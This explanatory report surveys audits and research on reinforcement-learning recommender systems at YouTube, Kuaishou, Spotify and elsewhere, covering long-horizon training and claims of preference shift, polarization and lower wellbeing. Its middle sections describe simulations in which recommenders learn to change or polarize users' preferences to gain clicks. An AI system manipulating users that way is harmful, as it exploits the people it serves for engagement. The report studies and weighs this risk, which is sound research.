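# What audits of deployed reinforcement-learning recommender systems have found

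## Recommender systems, long-horizon training and the three harms at issue

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees, such as the videos on YouTube's homepage, the posts in a Facebook feed or the podcasts on Spotify's home screen. Nearly all large ones learn from engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as watching, clicking, liking, replying or returning to the app. Since the late 2010s, some platforms have trained parts of these systems by reinforcement learning (RL), in which software learns to choose the actions that bring the most total reward over time. RL lets engineers take into account how a recommendation affects a user's behaviour a day or a month later, as well as whether it gets the next click.

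Engineers at the platforms present long-horizon training as a way to serve users better over time. Critics worry that it could also raise future engagement by changing users. They allege that such systems shift people's preferences, polarize them politically and lower their wellbeing. Outsiders find these claims hard to check because most platforms do not disclose how they train their ranking, and many studies record what a feed contains rather than how its users change.

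### From a catalogue to a feed

A page has to load quickly, so no platform can run its best model over every item it holds. Engineers therefore split the work into stages, which *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists as candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking.

Candidate generation cuts the catalogue down to a shortlist. According to *Representation Online Matters* (2023), the catalogue of a large system holds between a million and ten billion items, and the shortlist between a hundred and a thousand. Platforms usually run several generators side by side and pool their results. One might fetch posts from accounts the user follows, and another might fetch videos like those the user watched last. According to *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025), this stage favours recall over precision, letting in some irrelevant items so as not to miss relevant ones, because slower and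 more exact models come later. The stage matters to auditors because an item that no generator fetches cannot appear in the feed, however highly the ranking model would have scored it.

In the ranking stage, a model predicts how the user will respond to each item on the shortlist. Arvind Narayanan (2023), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, calls this prediction the core of the system. It is based on how people with a similar record responded to similar posts. X, formerly Twitter, published the code behind its "For You" feed in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). According to the description X (2026) supplies with the code, a model estimates the probability of fifteen responses to each post, including a like, a reply, a repost, a click and a report to moderators. The post's score is the sum of these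 probabilities, each multiplied by a weight, which is negative for responses such as blocking the author.

The choice of weights can change a feed substantially. Leaked Facebook documents summarised by Narayanan show that the company once counted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like. It cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020, after finding that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation.

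Finally, the platform adjusts the ranked list for goals that the predictions don't cover, such as variety or revenue. X, for example, lowers the scores of posts from an author who already appears in the list. Without a step like this, one or a few posters would fill the feed of anyone who had engaged with them.

RL can enter at any of these points. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes YouTube experiments in which the RL model was one of many candidate generators, and a separate model ranked the candidates from all of them. Knowing only that a platform "uses reinforcement learning" is therefore not enough to tell how much of the feed RL has shaped.

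### What reinforcement learning adds

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) applies the basic terms of RL to recommendation. The state is what the system has on record about the user when it chooses, such as past recommendations and the responses to them, declared interests, perhaps age, and the time of day. The action is the item or list of items that the system shows. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. The reward is a number that scores the result, such as the minutes the user watched. The user's next state depends partly on what the system has just shown, an effect that ordinary click prediction leaves out.

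One more quantity, the discount factor γ (gamma), sets how much the future counts. It lies between 0 and 1, and training looks for the policy that makes the following sum as large as possible on average:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward from the present recommendation, r₁ is the reward at the next step, and so on. If γ is 0, only r₀ counts, and the result is myopic ranking, which orders items by the predicted immediate response to each. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes this as common industry practice, in which a model is trained to predict the chance of a brief engagement and the system displays whatever scores highest. Long-horizon training uses a high enough γ and long enough steps that rewards from later sessions contribute substantially to the sum.

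In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, a paper on podcast recommendations at Spotify, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) interpret γ as the probability that a user stays after each period rather than quitting the app for good. The discounted sum then equals the total reward the platform can expect before that user leaves. If γ is 0.9, the average user stays for ten periods, since 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

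How long ten periods last depends on the length of a step. In the Spotify model a step is a day, and the team tracked listening over 60 days. Maystre and colleagues point to earlier RL recommenders with discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9 in which each step was a single recommendation, so the system optimized for only the next few recommendations. The "long term reward" in the YouTube work of Chen and colleagues covered 4 to 10 hours. Critics worry about effects over days and weeks, but an engineering paper with "long-term" in its title may cover only a few hours.

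### Two videos

An invented example shows what the discount factor does. A system earns one point of reward per minute watched and must choose between two videos. Video A yields 10 minutes of watching now and nothing later. Video B yields 8 minutes now and one extra minute on every later visit.

With γ = 0, the system compares 10 with 8 and picks A. With γ = 0.9, the later minutes from B are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9. B is then worth 8 + 9 = 17, so the system picks B. The two options are equal at γ = 2/3, and the system picks B only above that value. A system with γ = 0.5 counts later visits but still picks A, because B is worth only 9.

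In practice nobody hands the system the figure of one extra minute. It estimates such figures from the logs of past users, and one common method, which Ie and colleagues tested on YouTube, works backwards from visit to visit. The system keeps a running estimate Q of the value of showing item a to a user in state s. Each time it observes a reward r, followed by a new state s′ and a new recommendation a′, it adjusts the estimate:

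Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment. In the example, a user who has seen B watches one extra minute on every later visit, which at γ = 0.9 is worth 10 points. The estimate for B therefore settles at 8 + 0.9 × 10 = 17, which includes credit for the extra minutes on later visits.

The update does not record why the user spent the later minutes on the platform. B may have been the first lesson of a good Spanish course, and the user, who had wanted to learn Spanish for years, returns for the next one. Or B may have given the user a new appetite for celebrity feuds, of which the platform has an endless supply. Both histories produce one extra minute per visit and hence the same reward. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that a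 system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would perform well by the usual engagement metrics so long as the user stayed engaged. Some formal arguments conclude that long-horizon training favours the second history, but the reward is ambiguous whether or not they are right.

Spotify's engineers found that the podcasts a listener is most likely to try once are often not the ones they would stick with, and rebuilt part of the system to favour podcasts that listeners would stick with. They treat a lasting listening habit as a sign of satisfaction. That is plausible for podcasts, but they are still optimising for listening rather than for satisfaction itself.

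The distinction between myopic and long-horizon systems is less sharp than the two settings of γ suggest. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, a paper from Pinterest, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) write retention (whether, and how soon, users come back) as a discounted sum like the one above, with a reward of 1 whenever the user returns within a set window. They don't optimise this sum directly, because returns are rare, arrive late and are hard to credit to any one recommendation. Instead, they train their models on behaviour within the session, such as saving an item, that tends to precede a return. The technique works with ordinary prediction models as well as with RL, so a platform can pursue retention without RL. Its staff can also do so by hand, by keeping the product changes that bring more people back. X's published formula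 looks myopic because it adds up predicted responses to the post on display. However, the description gives neither the weights nor how X sets them, and if X tuned them to increase return visits, the formula would be indirectly optimised for a long horizon.

### The three alleged harms

To say that a recommender caused any of the three harms is to say that people turned out differently under it than they would have under another recommender, or under none. Much of the dispute over the evidence is about which comparison to use.

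Preference shift occurs when what a system shows a user changes what that user wants or values. Clicks alone cannot establish it. A user whose feed fills up with cooking videos may have acquired a new taste, or the system may have taken a month to discover an old one. Better evidence would come from similar users who spent time with different recommenders and then chose from the same neutral menu or told a survey what they wanted. If their choices or answers differed, the recommender would be the likely cause. Because people's tastes change anyway, Carroll and colleagues suggest "natural" drift as one baseline, which they approximate by asking how preferences would move if recommendations were random. A shift would be benign if it matched the baseline or if users endorsed it in retrospect. In 2022 they noted that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs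 in practice.

Much of the research on polarization concerns affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and towards the other, rather than how far apart their opinions on issues have moved. Surveys ask people to rate each side, so someone who gives their own side 80 out of 100 and the other side 30 has a gap of 50. A wider gap among people randomly assigned to one feed than among those assigned to another would be evidence of harm. A feed full of partisan insults would not be enough evidence, because its readers may already have felt that way. A gap that stays the same even when the content of the feed changes markedly would be a benign finding, and a narrower gap would be evidence of benefit.

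Lower wellbeing covers worse mood, less satisfaction with life, more loneliness, anxiety or depression, and poorer sleep. Time spent on an app is a poor measure of any of these, since people also spend hours on things that do them good. Better evidence would be a fall in scores on established questionnaires relative to a randomly assigned comparison group, or consistent reports from users that they regret the time. Narayanan gives a reason to expect such regret. Systems that learn from swipes and watch time pick up automatic reactions, and a person may dwell on an angry video that they later wish they had skipped. Increased use would be benign if people felt no worse.

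Questionnaires use different scales, so researchers often state effects in standard deviations (SDs), a unit based on how widely people's scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 SD moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, and how much that matters depends on how many people are affected.

A study that finds no effect is reassuring only if it could have detected one. The Spotify paper reports that even large and lasting changes to recommendations, tested on large numbers of users, often can't be distinguished from ordinary noise in user behaviour. It compares valuing a single recommendation to measuring what one unhealthy meal does to lifetime health. Experiments on individual users can also miss collective harm because they assume that each user's behaviour is independent of everyone else's. Narayanan argues that damage to democracy, for example, would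 reach the comparison group too.

### Exposure and effect

The evidence on these claims comes from five kinds of source. Company reports are papers and posts in which engineers describe their own systems, usually with results from A/B tests (randomised comparisons of two versions of a product on live users). Some audits use automated fake accounts, which *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) and much of the field call sock puppets, to imitate a type of user and record how the platform responds. Other audits collect what real users saw in their feeds, for instance through a browser extension that volunteers install. Randomised experiments assign people by chance to different feeds, often the platform's ranked feed and a chronological one (posts from followed accounts, newest first), and compare the outcomes. Internal documents, which reach the public through leaks, lawsuits and regulators,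 can show what a company measured and what its staff believed.

These sources differ in whether they give evidence of exposure, meaning what a feed shows, or of effect, meaning what that does to a person. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok, sets out the usual steps of an algorithmic audit: pose a question, script a user profile and a sequence of actions, have bots or hired people carry out the script, record what the platform serves, and analyse the record. Every step concerns exposure. If a sock puppet (an account run by a script) watches one diet video and then receives fifty more, each stricter than the last, the researcher has documented a rabbit hole, a run of recommendations that grows narrower or more extreme as the user follows it. This doesn't show whether the videos would harm a person's body image. It also doesn't show what a person would have chosen to watch, because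 the account followed a script, whereas a person might have scrolled past the second video or gone looking for all fifty.

According to Narayanan, users on most platforms engage with fewer than one in a hundred recommended posts, and even on TikTok the figure is only a little over 5%. A post can affect someone who doesn't click on it, but a count of the posts shown to users will still overstate how many had an effect.

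An audit can also miss real harm. A feed of individually harmless clips may do real damage if it keeps a teenager awake until two in the morning, but an auditor who searched it for extreme content would find nothing.

The case against long-horizon training requires one more causal step. The training must change what the feed shows, and that change must then affect the person. An audit of a platform that keeps its training secret can document what the feed shows without establishing either step. An experiment that replaces a ranked feed with a chronological one can measure a change in people, but it can't isolate the effect of long-horizon training because the two feeds differ in far more than the discount factor γ.

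## Why long-horizon training might change what people want

Critics of long-horizon training argue that it rewards a system for changing its users so that they are easier to please. The computer scientist Stuart Russell brought this concern to a wide audience in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, and over the next few years several groups developed it using mathematics and simulations. At the time, engineers at Google were making almost the opposite argument, that a system trained over a longer horizon would show less clickbait because clickbait puts people off the service later.

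Both arguments rest mainly on simulated users. Researchers assume a rule for how people change and then work out what a recommender would do to people who follow it, so the conclusions depend on how accurately the rule describes real people.

### Changing the users instead of the predictions

Suppose a news site judges its recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that the recommender can score better by changing its audience. Inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderates away, leaving an audience whose clicks are easier to predict. The articles may also change what the remaining readers like.

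A myopic learner should have no incentive to change its users, since doing so only increases reward later. Krueger and colleagues tested this in a small game in which an agent makes one of two moves each round. "Defecting" adds half a point to the present round but subtracts a full point from the next. An agent trained with a discount factor γ of 0 should therefore always defect, and the simplest learners did. But when the researchers trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, large populations often ended up cooperating, which gives up reward now for more later, even though γ was still 0.

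Q-learning, a close relative of the estimation method that Ie and colleagues tried on YouTube, sometimes failed even without such selection. In three of five runs with γ = 0, the agent cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. It tended to repeat its last move, so its cooperative moves mostly followed other cooperative moves, and it overestimated the value of cooperating. So a platform's engineers can set γ to 0 and still get behaviour that isn't myopic.

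Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news recommender with several types of user and article. They assumed that showing people a topic always increases their interest in it, and that people visit more or less often depending on how much they like the top article. The recommender was an ordinary click predictor. Adding selection among 20 copies made its predictions more accurate, but also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that a weak recommender can't respond to the incentive. The researchers stress that some drift was bound to happen under these rules, but they found that a change in the training procedure can increase it.

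### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, apply the worry directly to RL. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, whereas Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records of the two, yet Alice is likelier to click on an article about federal politics. A causal diagram of the problem therefore needs a variable for opinions that the system doesn't record. With that variable added, a recommendation can lead to reward by two routes:

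- recommendation → recorded clicks → reward
- recommendation → the user's opinions → later clicks → reward

A recommender can get clicks by matching users' preferences or by changing them. Designers want it to do the first, but the reward counts clicks from both. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if changing users' opinions would increase the reward. They call it "exploited" only if the trained system makes some recommendation that it would not have made if recommendations couldn't affect preferences. An outsider can't check this directly, because it requires comparing the real system with one trained in a hypothetical world where recommendations have no such effect.

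In a simulation, researchers can watch a recommender develop a strategy of changing what users want. Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated sessions of 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, with clicks as the reward. Their five users ranged from strong left to strong right. The strong-left user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing item and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The crucial assumption is that showing partisans an item from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on items from their own. This is a much simplified version of a finding by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

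The system, trained by Q-learning, learned a strategy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing items, and their responses distinguished them from other types of user. It then showed them mostly right-wing items, which they seldom clicked. For the second half, it switched to left-wing items, which they now clicked more often. It treated right-wing users the same way, with left and right reversed. Centrists, who could not be polarized in the model, got recommendations close to their original tastes.

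A much cruder method, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned a similar total. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming because training kept converging on the polarizing strategy when a safer one did about as well. But it also means that deliberate polarization added little engagement, even in a simulation built to reward it. The simulated users also couldn't leave. A real person shown a long run of articles they disliked might close the app, and a long-horizon reward would include that loss.

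### Forecasting a shift from logged data

Carroll and colleagues wanted platforms to be able to detect preference shifts before releasing a new recommender. Their method trains a neural network on ordinary logs of the lists that users saw and the items they picked. To predict a user's next pick, the network must first estimate the user's current preferences, which a fixed formula then converts into the probability of picking each item on the list.

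Once trained, the network can simulate a user. The new recommender produces a list, the simulated user picks an item, the pick is added to the history, and the network updates its estimate of the user's preferences. Repeating these steps many times forecasts how preferences would change under a recommender that no real person has used.

The forecast doesn't show whether the movement is bad. Rather than define a bad shift, Carroll and colleagues list a few "safe shifts", changes they trust not to be very harmful. These include no change from the user's initial preferences and "natural" drift under random recommendations. They then ask how much the user would have valued the same recommendations if the user's preferences had followed a safe shift. A low value is a reason to investigate. Engineers can also add these values to the training objective, so the system loses reward for moving people's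 preferences away from the safe shifts.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users who gradually adopt whatever preferences they expect the feed to serve well, an idea from an economic model in which people choose their preferences. They also made users with certain tastes choose more predictably, so that a recommender could score higher by moving other users towards those tastes. The table gives the cumulative scores, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

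| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| RL with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

RL produced the most engagement, but its recommendations had no value when judged by the users' original preferences. The penalty corrected most of that problem and reduced RL's engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, though a platform might disagree.

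These figures depend on knowing the simulated users' true preferences. When the researchers used only the network's estimates, they still ranked the RL systems correctly, but the estimates were too high for the system without a penalty, whose three scores summed to 8.91 instead of the true 6.33. An engineer relying on the forecast would have seen that there was a problem but underestimated its size. The researchers also say they chose a setting in which RL would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may not all be like that.

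### Myopic training and other remedies

Keeping the system myopic is only a partial remedy. In the table above, the myopic recommender did less damage than RL but still shifted people's preferences. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues at Facebook, 2021) shows how this can happen without any planning. It models a system that scores items by the user's likely interest and shows high-scoring items more often. It assumes that users come to like recommended items slightly more if the items already suit them, and slightly less if they don't. Each response makes the next recommendations more selective, which strengthens the user's tastes further. Even if this drift is mild, preferences in the model never settle without outside intervention. This process, called preference amplification, is stronger when the system sticks closely to the top-scoring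 items.

They also ran an experiment on a large live video recommender, ranking videos with borderline nudity lower for users who consistently saw a lot of them. These users saw fewer of them, and overall engagement rose by 2%. This shows that the existing ranking was giving these users more borderline nudity than was good for engagement, but not that anyone's tastes had shifted.

A subtler remedy keeps the long horizon but gives no credit for anything gained by changing the user. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) illustrates this with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, and pushing them into the river would open it. Under ordinary training, pushing earns 10 points and the long way round earns only 1. Path-specific training calculates the reward of each plan as if the person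 stayed where they were, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent still uses the short path, so it can respond to changes that it has no incentive to cause.

One method trains a recommender by scoring future clicks as if the user's tastes had developed under some default, such as random recommendations. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in Krueger's toy news recommender, where it slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, and even completely random recommendations caused some, because the simulated users grow fonder of whatever they see. The method removes the incentive to change people's preferences but doesn't prevent unintended changes, so it is safe only where those changes are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and say that it seems hard to prove.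 Engineers would also need to simulate how each user's tastes would have developed under the default, since experiments can't reveal effects of this kind beyond a single step.

Krueger and colleagues had proposed a simpler method, rotating learners among separate groups of users so that no learner could benefit from the changes it caused. This worked well in their game but not in the news recommender.

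Every remedy that protects a user's existing or "natural" preferences can also hinder changes the user would welcome. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics on their own, but whose recommender still shows them very little of it because it relies on an old model of their tastes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared eight possible objectives for systems that can influence people's preferences in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Each objective either risked rewarding unwanted influence or was so cautious that, in many of their examples, the best policy was to do nothing.

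### The case for a longer horizon

These proposals can obscure a drawback of myopic training. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* states that systems focused only on clicks or watch time often reduce long-term satisfaction, retention and trust. The clearest model of why is in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, by Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues at Google (2019), which divides recommendations into "Choc" and "Kale". Choc gets a strong immediate response but gradually lowers satisfaction with the service, while Kale gets a weaker response and gradually raises satisfaction.

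The model keeps a running balance p of the user's past experience. In their main experiment, each recommendation multiplies the old balance by 0.9, then adds 1 for Kale or subtracts 1 for Choc. Satisfaction s lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the balance:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.25p))

Average engagement is 8s for Choc and 2s for Kale, where s is the user's satisfaction, so a myopic system always recommends Choc. The balance then falls towards −10, satisfaction drops to about 0.08, and each recommendation yields engagement of only about 0.6. Always recommending Kale would yield about 1.8, and alternating the two about 2.6. The best long-horizon policy in the model shows Kale to dissatisfied users and Choc to satisfied ones, so a longer horizon reduces clickbait but doesn't eliminate it.

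This result also follows from the model's assumptions. Choc lowers satisfaction by definition, and the model has no variable for what users want, so its users can't develop a craving for Choc. The assumption that satisfaction changes slowly has some support from live systems. Mladenov and colleagues cite earlier Google research in which people became more or less willing to click over several months in response to changes in the quality and number of ads.

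The benefit is hard to learn because it appears so slowly. A policy's influence on satisfaction can take tens of thousands of interactions to develop, and any single recommendation contributes almost nothing to it. When the researchers added noise to the system's estimate of satisfaction, Q-learning could barely distinguish Choc from Kale except with the most satisfied users. Making the system repeat each choice several times in a row improved performance, nearly doubling it in some tests. The same difficulty ought to apply to manipulation. If a system can't detect the benefit of recommending Kale over months, it will also struggle to detect the benefit of slowly changing someone's politics.

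Critics fear that RL recommenders can change what users want, and proponents see the same ability as an advantage. Mladenov and colleagues say that much of the promise of RL lies in influencing users' hidden states, for example by creating new interests.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues show that a longer horizon can encourage influence that raises reward later and discourage influence that lowers it later. In one of their examples, a man called Bob dislikes conspiracy theories but would love them once converted. The first exposure scores −100 and each later one +100, so converting him yields a positive total from the third step onwards. They prove a more general version for cases where a person can change once and can't change back. If the average reward available after the change exceeds the best available without it, a sufficiently long horizon always favours making the change. In their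 clickbait example, users lose trust in the recommendations, and a longer horizon takes that loss into account. Which effect matters more on a given platform depends on its users and can't be worked out mathematically.

### From simulations to live systems

Some later studies came closer to real users. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) used about 51 million Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to test the theory that companies profit from making users predictable and therefore make it harder for users to change their tastes. Its measure, Barrier-to-Exit, adds up a user's ratings in a category between a spell of unusually strong interest and one of unusually weak interest. It rose over the two decades among the 50,626 users whose tastes had changed by this definition. But the data don't include what Amazon recommended, and with a sample this large even a tiny trend is statistically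 significant. The study also isn't about RL, so it is little help in judging the effect of a longer horizon.

Other researchers have continued to build simulations. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) gives RL agents rewards designed to encourage manipulation, and states that it does not aim to prove that this happens now. *Influencing Bandits* (2024) likewise studies algorithms that shape preferences on purpose, rather than manipulation as a side effect of seeking engagement. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) simulates users with language models instead of hand-written rules, giving each a profile, a memory and periodic reflection on its experience. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) takes a more optimistic approach and trains a system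 to keep its recommendations varied, but the users who respond or drop out are simulated from logged data. More elaborate simulated users still need to be checked against people, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that outsiders can rarely get access to the systems needed for such checks.

Both camps expect long-horizon training to increase retention and total engagement, so the gains that YouTube and the Chinese video app Kuaishou report from RL aren't evidence for one camp over the other. Both also expect some recommendations that get few clicks now but increase engagement later, since Kale and the right-wing articles shown to left-wing users both fit that description.

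If the critics are right, people who use a long-horizon system will move further from their original tastes than similar people who use a myopic one. Their new tastes will be easy to serve, perhaps because the platform has plenty of suitable content or because people with those tastes click more predictably. The difference between the groups should remain when both choose from the same neutral menu, and people asked in advance would often not have wanted the change. The recommendations that cause the change should go mainly to users whose tastes can be changed, as they did in the simulation with partisans and centrists.

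If the Google engineers are right, the long-horizon feed will contain less material that people click on and then regret. Immediate clicks may fall while return visits rise, and users will say they are more satisfied with the service. All of this could happen without any change in their tastes.

Facebook's model predicts that feeds and tastes will narrow under myopic ranking too, so a rabbit hole on a platform that hasn't disclosed how it trains its recommender would not be evidence for or against long-horizon training. And if long-term effects are as hard to learn as Mladenov and colleagues found, a system trained on them may show people much the same things as a myopic one.

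## Which deployed systems use reinforcement learning and what their operators report

YouTube and Kuaishou have both described live RL systems whose reward includes outcomes beyond the next click, and both report that these systems increase engagement, usually by less than one percent. Whether such a system fits the critics' claim depends on what the RL component controls, what it is rewarded for, how far into the future that reward extends, and whether the company launched the system or only tested it.

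*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes two systems that used long-horizon RL in live products but don't model how a user's behaviour develops. Meta uses RL to tune the software that bids in ad auctions on behalf of advertisers. It plans over campaigns of up to a week to improve the campaign's results. The Chinese shopping site Taobao tested RL for ranking newly listed products, with one step per day. The state was a product's history of views and sales, so the system planned for how the product would perform over time, not for how shoppers' habits would change. In a one-week test in 2021, new products gained 8.67% more page views.

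### YouTube's candidate generator

The YouTube model that Chen and colleagues describe picks candidates from millions of videos, giving each a probability based on what the user has watched. It is trained with a method called REINFORCE, which raises the probability of videos whose recommendation was followed by a lot of reward over the next 4 to 10 hours.

YouTube can't let a half-trained model experiment freely on users, so it trains the model on logs of recommendations that other systems made. Items those systems favoured are overrepresented in the logs. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten items worth 1 to 10 points and an old system that showed the worst item ten times as often as the best. Without a correction, the new model recommends each item in proportion to its value multiplied by how often the old system showed it. The best item scores 10 × 1 and the worst 1 × 10,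 so the model recommends them equally often.

Off-policy correction fixes this by giving each logged example a weight:

weight = π(a | s) / β(a | s)

Here π is the new model's probability of recommending video a to a user in state s, and β is the probability under the old systems, which a second network estimates from the logs. If the old systems recommended a video 10% of the time in some situation and the new model would recommend it 2% of the time, the example counts a fifth as much. Very large weights make training erratic, so the engineers capped them at about 20. With the correction, the model in the ten-item example learns to pick the best item.

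It then has the opposite fault of putting almost all its probability on one video, although the generator has to supply a whole list. If the system draws K videos, the chance that a given video appears at least once is 1 − (1 − π)^K. Training the model on that chance multiplies each update by a further term:

K(1 − π)^(K − 1)

YouTube used K = 16, which makes the term about 14 for a video with a probability of 1% and less than 0.1 for a video with a probability of 30%, which already appears in almost every list. Training therefore raises the probability of promising videos that seldom appear and barely changes that of videos that are already recommended often.

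The engineers tested each change on live users against the version then in production, so the gains can't be added together.

| Change | Viewing time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from some randomised recommendations | +0.07% | – |
| Off-policy correction | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K term | +0.85% | −0.16% |

The off-policy correction also nearly tripled the share of candidates from outside the most frequently nominated videos. The system therefore used more of the catalogue, but this doesn't show whether any one user's list became more varied.

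Chen and colleagues took the rise in videos viewed as a sign that users were enjoying themselves more. When the top-K term then led people to watch slightly fewer videos for longer, the researchers saw that as a better experience too. Either interpretation may be right, but they did not ask users about their experience.

These results provide little evidence about long-horizon training, because both groups in every test had the same reward function. The gains came from better use of the logs and better lists. Rawat likewise notes that the paper doesn't isolate the benefit of planning ahead and includes no test with a different discount factor.

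Chen and colleagues' off-policy correction accounted for the choice of the current video but not for the later choices that helped produce the reward. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the correction to later steps by multiplying the weights over several consecutive choices. As its title indicates, it still optimizes at the level of the session.

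### YouTube's ranking

Ie and colleagues worked on the ranking stage and on a longer timescale. Users see lists, which the paper calls slates, and the enormous number of possible lists made learning difficult. Even a small simulation with 20 candidates and three places had 1,140 possible lists, and a system that had to learn a separate value for each one learned slowly.

Their method, SlateQ, learns a long-term value for each item and then builds the value of the list from those:

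value of list = sum over items of (chance that the user picks the item × long-term value of the item)

Suppose a list holds two videos. The user has a 30% chance of picking the first, which has a long-term value of 10, and a 20% chance of picking the second, which has a long-term value of 20. The list is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 7. This sum is valid only if the user picks at most one video and what happens next depends only on that video. A video that the user scrolls past therefore has no effect in this model, even if its thumbnail was upsetting.

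The live test ran for three weeks on YouTube's homepage. The production ranker scored videos partly by expected immediate engagement. The experimental version replaced this with an estimate of cumulative engagement over later homepage visits. Both versions used the same network design, input data and other score components. Users with the experimental version spent significantly more time per session throughout the test. The paper shows the gain in a chart but gives no percentage in the text.

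Of all the operators' experiments, this one comes closest to changing only the length of the horizon. The engineers discounted rewards by the time between visits and cut off each user's history after "N days", but they disclosed neither N nor the discount rate, so the horizon's length is unclear. They also describe a test rather than a launch.

YouTube did launch a later system, described in *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). It uses a small neural network to combine predictions of short-term behaviour, such as the chance of a click, into a ranking score. YouTube introduced it first on the Watch page, which suggests what to play next, and then on the homepage and in Shorts, its short-video feed. It replaced a hand-designed formula whose settings engineers had tuned by Bayesian optimisation, an automated search that uses the results of earlier trials to choose which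 settings to try next.

The new system credits a video only with its "lift", the extra reward expected if the user clicks on it instead of leaving the page. A user who leaves the Watch page may well return through the homepage. If the reward from that later visit would be 6 and the total after clicking on a video would be 8, the video gets credit for 2. The score is

[chance of clicking / (chance of clicking + chance of leaving)] × lift

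where both chances apply at the moment the user looks at the video.

The first version beat the old formula by 0.21% on YouTube's main metric, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04% to 0.38%. Accounting for the chance of leaving added another 0.66%. When the engineers tested setting the value of leaving to zero, as much earlier work had done, the Watch page's contribution rose by 0.2% but the total for the platform fell by 0.46%. A component can therefore look successful by taking viewing from other parts of the same service, which is a reason to distrust gains measured on a single page.

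Wu and colleagues call their main metric long-term cumulative user satisfaction and cite a 2021 YouTube paper for its definition. They don't give the discount factor. The system learns from histories of the past few days and adds up the rewards in them, so its horizon can hardly be longer than that. The launch test doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon, because the old formula and the new network differ in many other ways.

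### Ranking weights at Kuaishou and Tencent

Kuaishou has disclosed the system that most closely matches what critics describe. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) presents RLUR, which learns to bring people back to the app sooner. Other models predict eight responses to each video, including watching for a long time, liking and commenting. Each time the app requests videos, RLUR sets how much each prediction counts toward a video's total score, and the app shows the six videos with the highest scores.

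When a user reopens the app, the system records the time since their last session. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the discounted sum of these gaps. The discount applies once per session, with γ = 0.95, so by the calculation used earlier for Spotify, the horizon is about twenty sessions. Most gaps last several hours, so twenty sessions span days. The engineers also reward watch time and interactions within the session, because return visits alone give the system too little to learn from.

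The gap between a user's visits depends on much besides the recommendations. Heavy users return quickly whatever they see, so Cai and colleagues trained separate policies for more and less active users and divided each gap by its predicted length. The reward then reflects whether the user came back sooner than expected.

In a live test, Kuaishou randomly split users between RLUR and a standard search method that looks for good weights without planning ahead. After more than 100 days, RLUR users opened the app 0.45% more often. Daily users were 0.2% higher, next-day retention 0.053% higher and seven-day retention 0.063% higher. For someone who opens the app ten times a day, 0.45% is about one extra opening every three weeks, although an average can hide larger effects on some people. Kuaishou fully launched the system.

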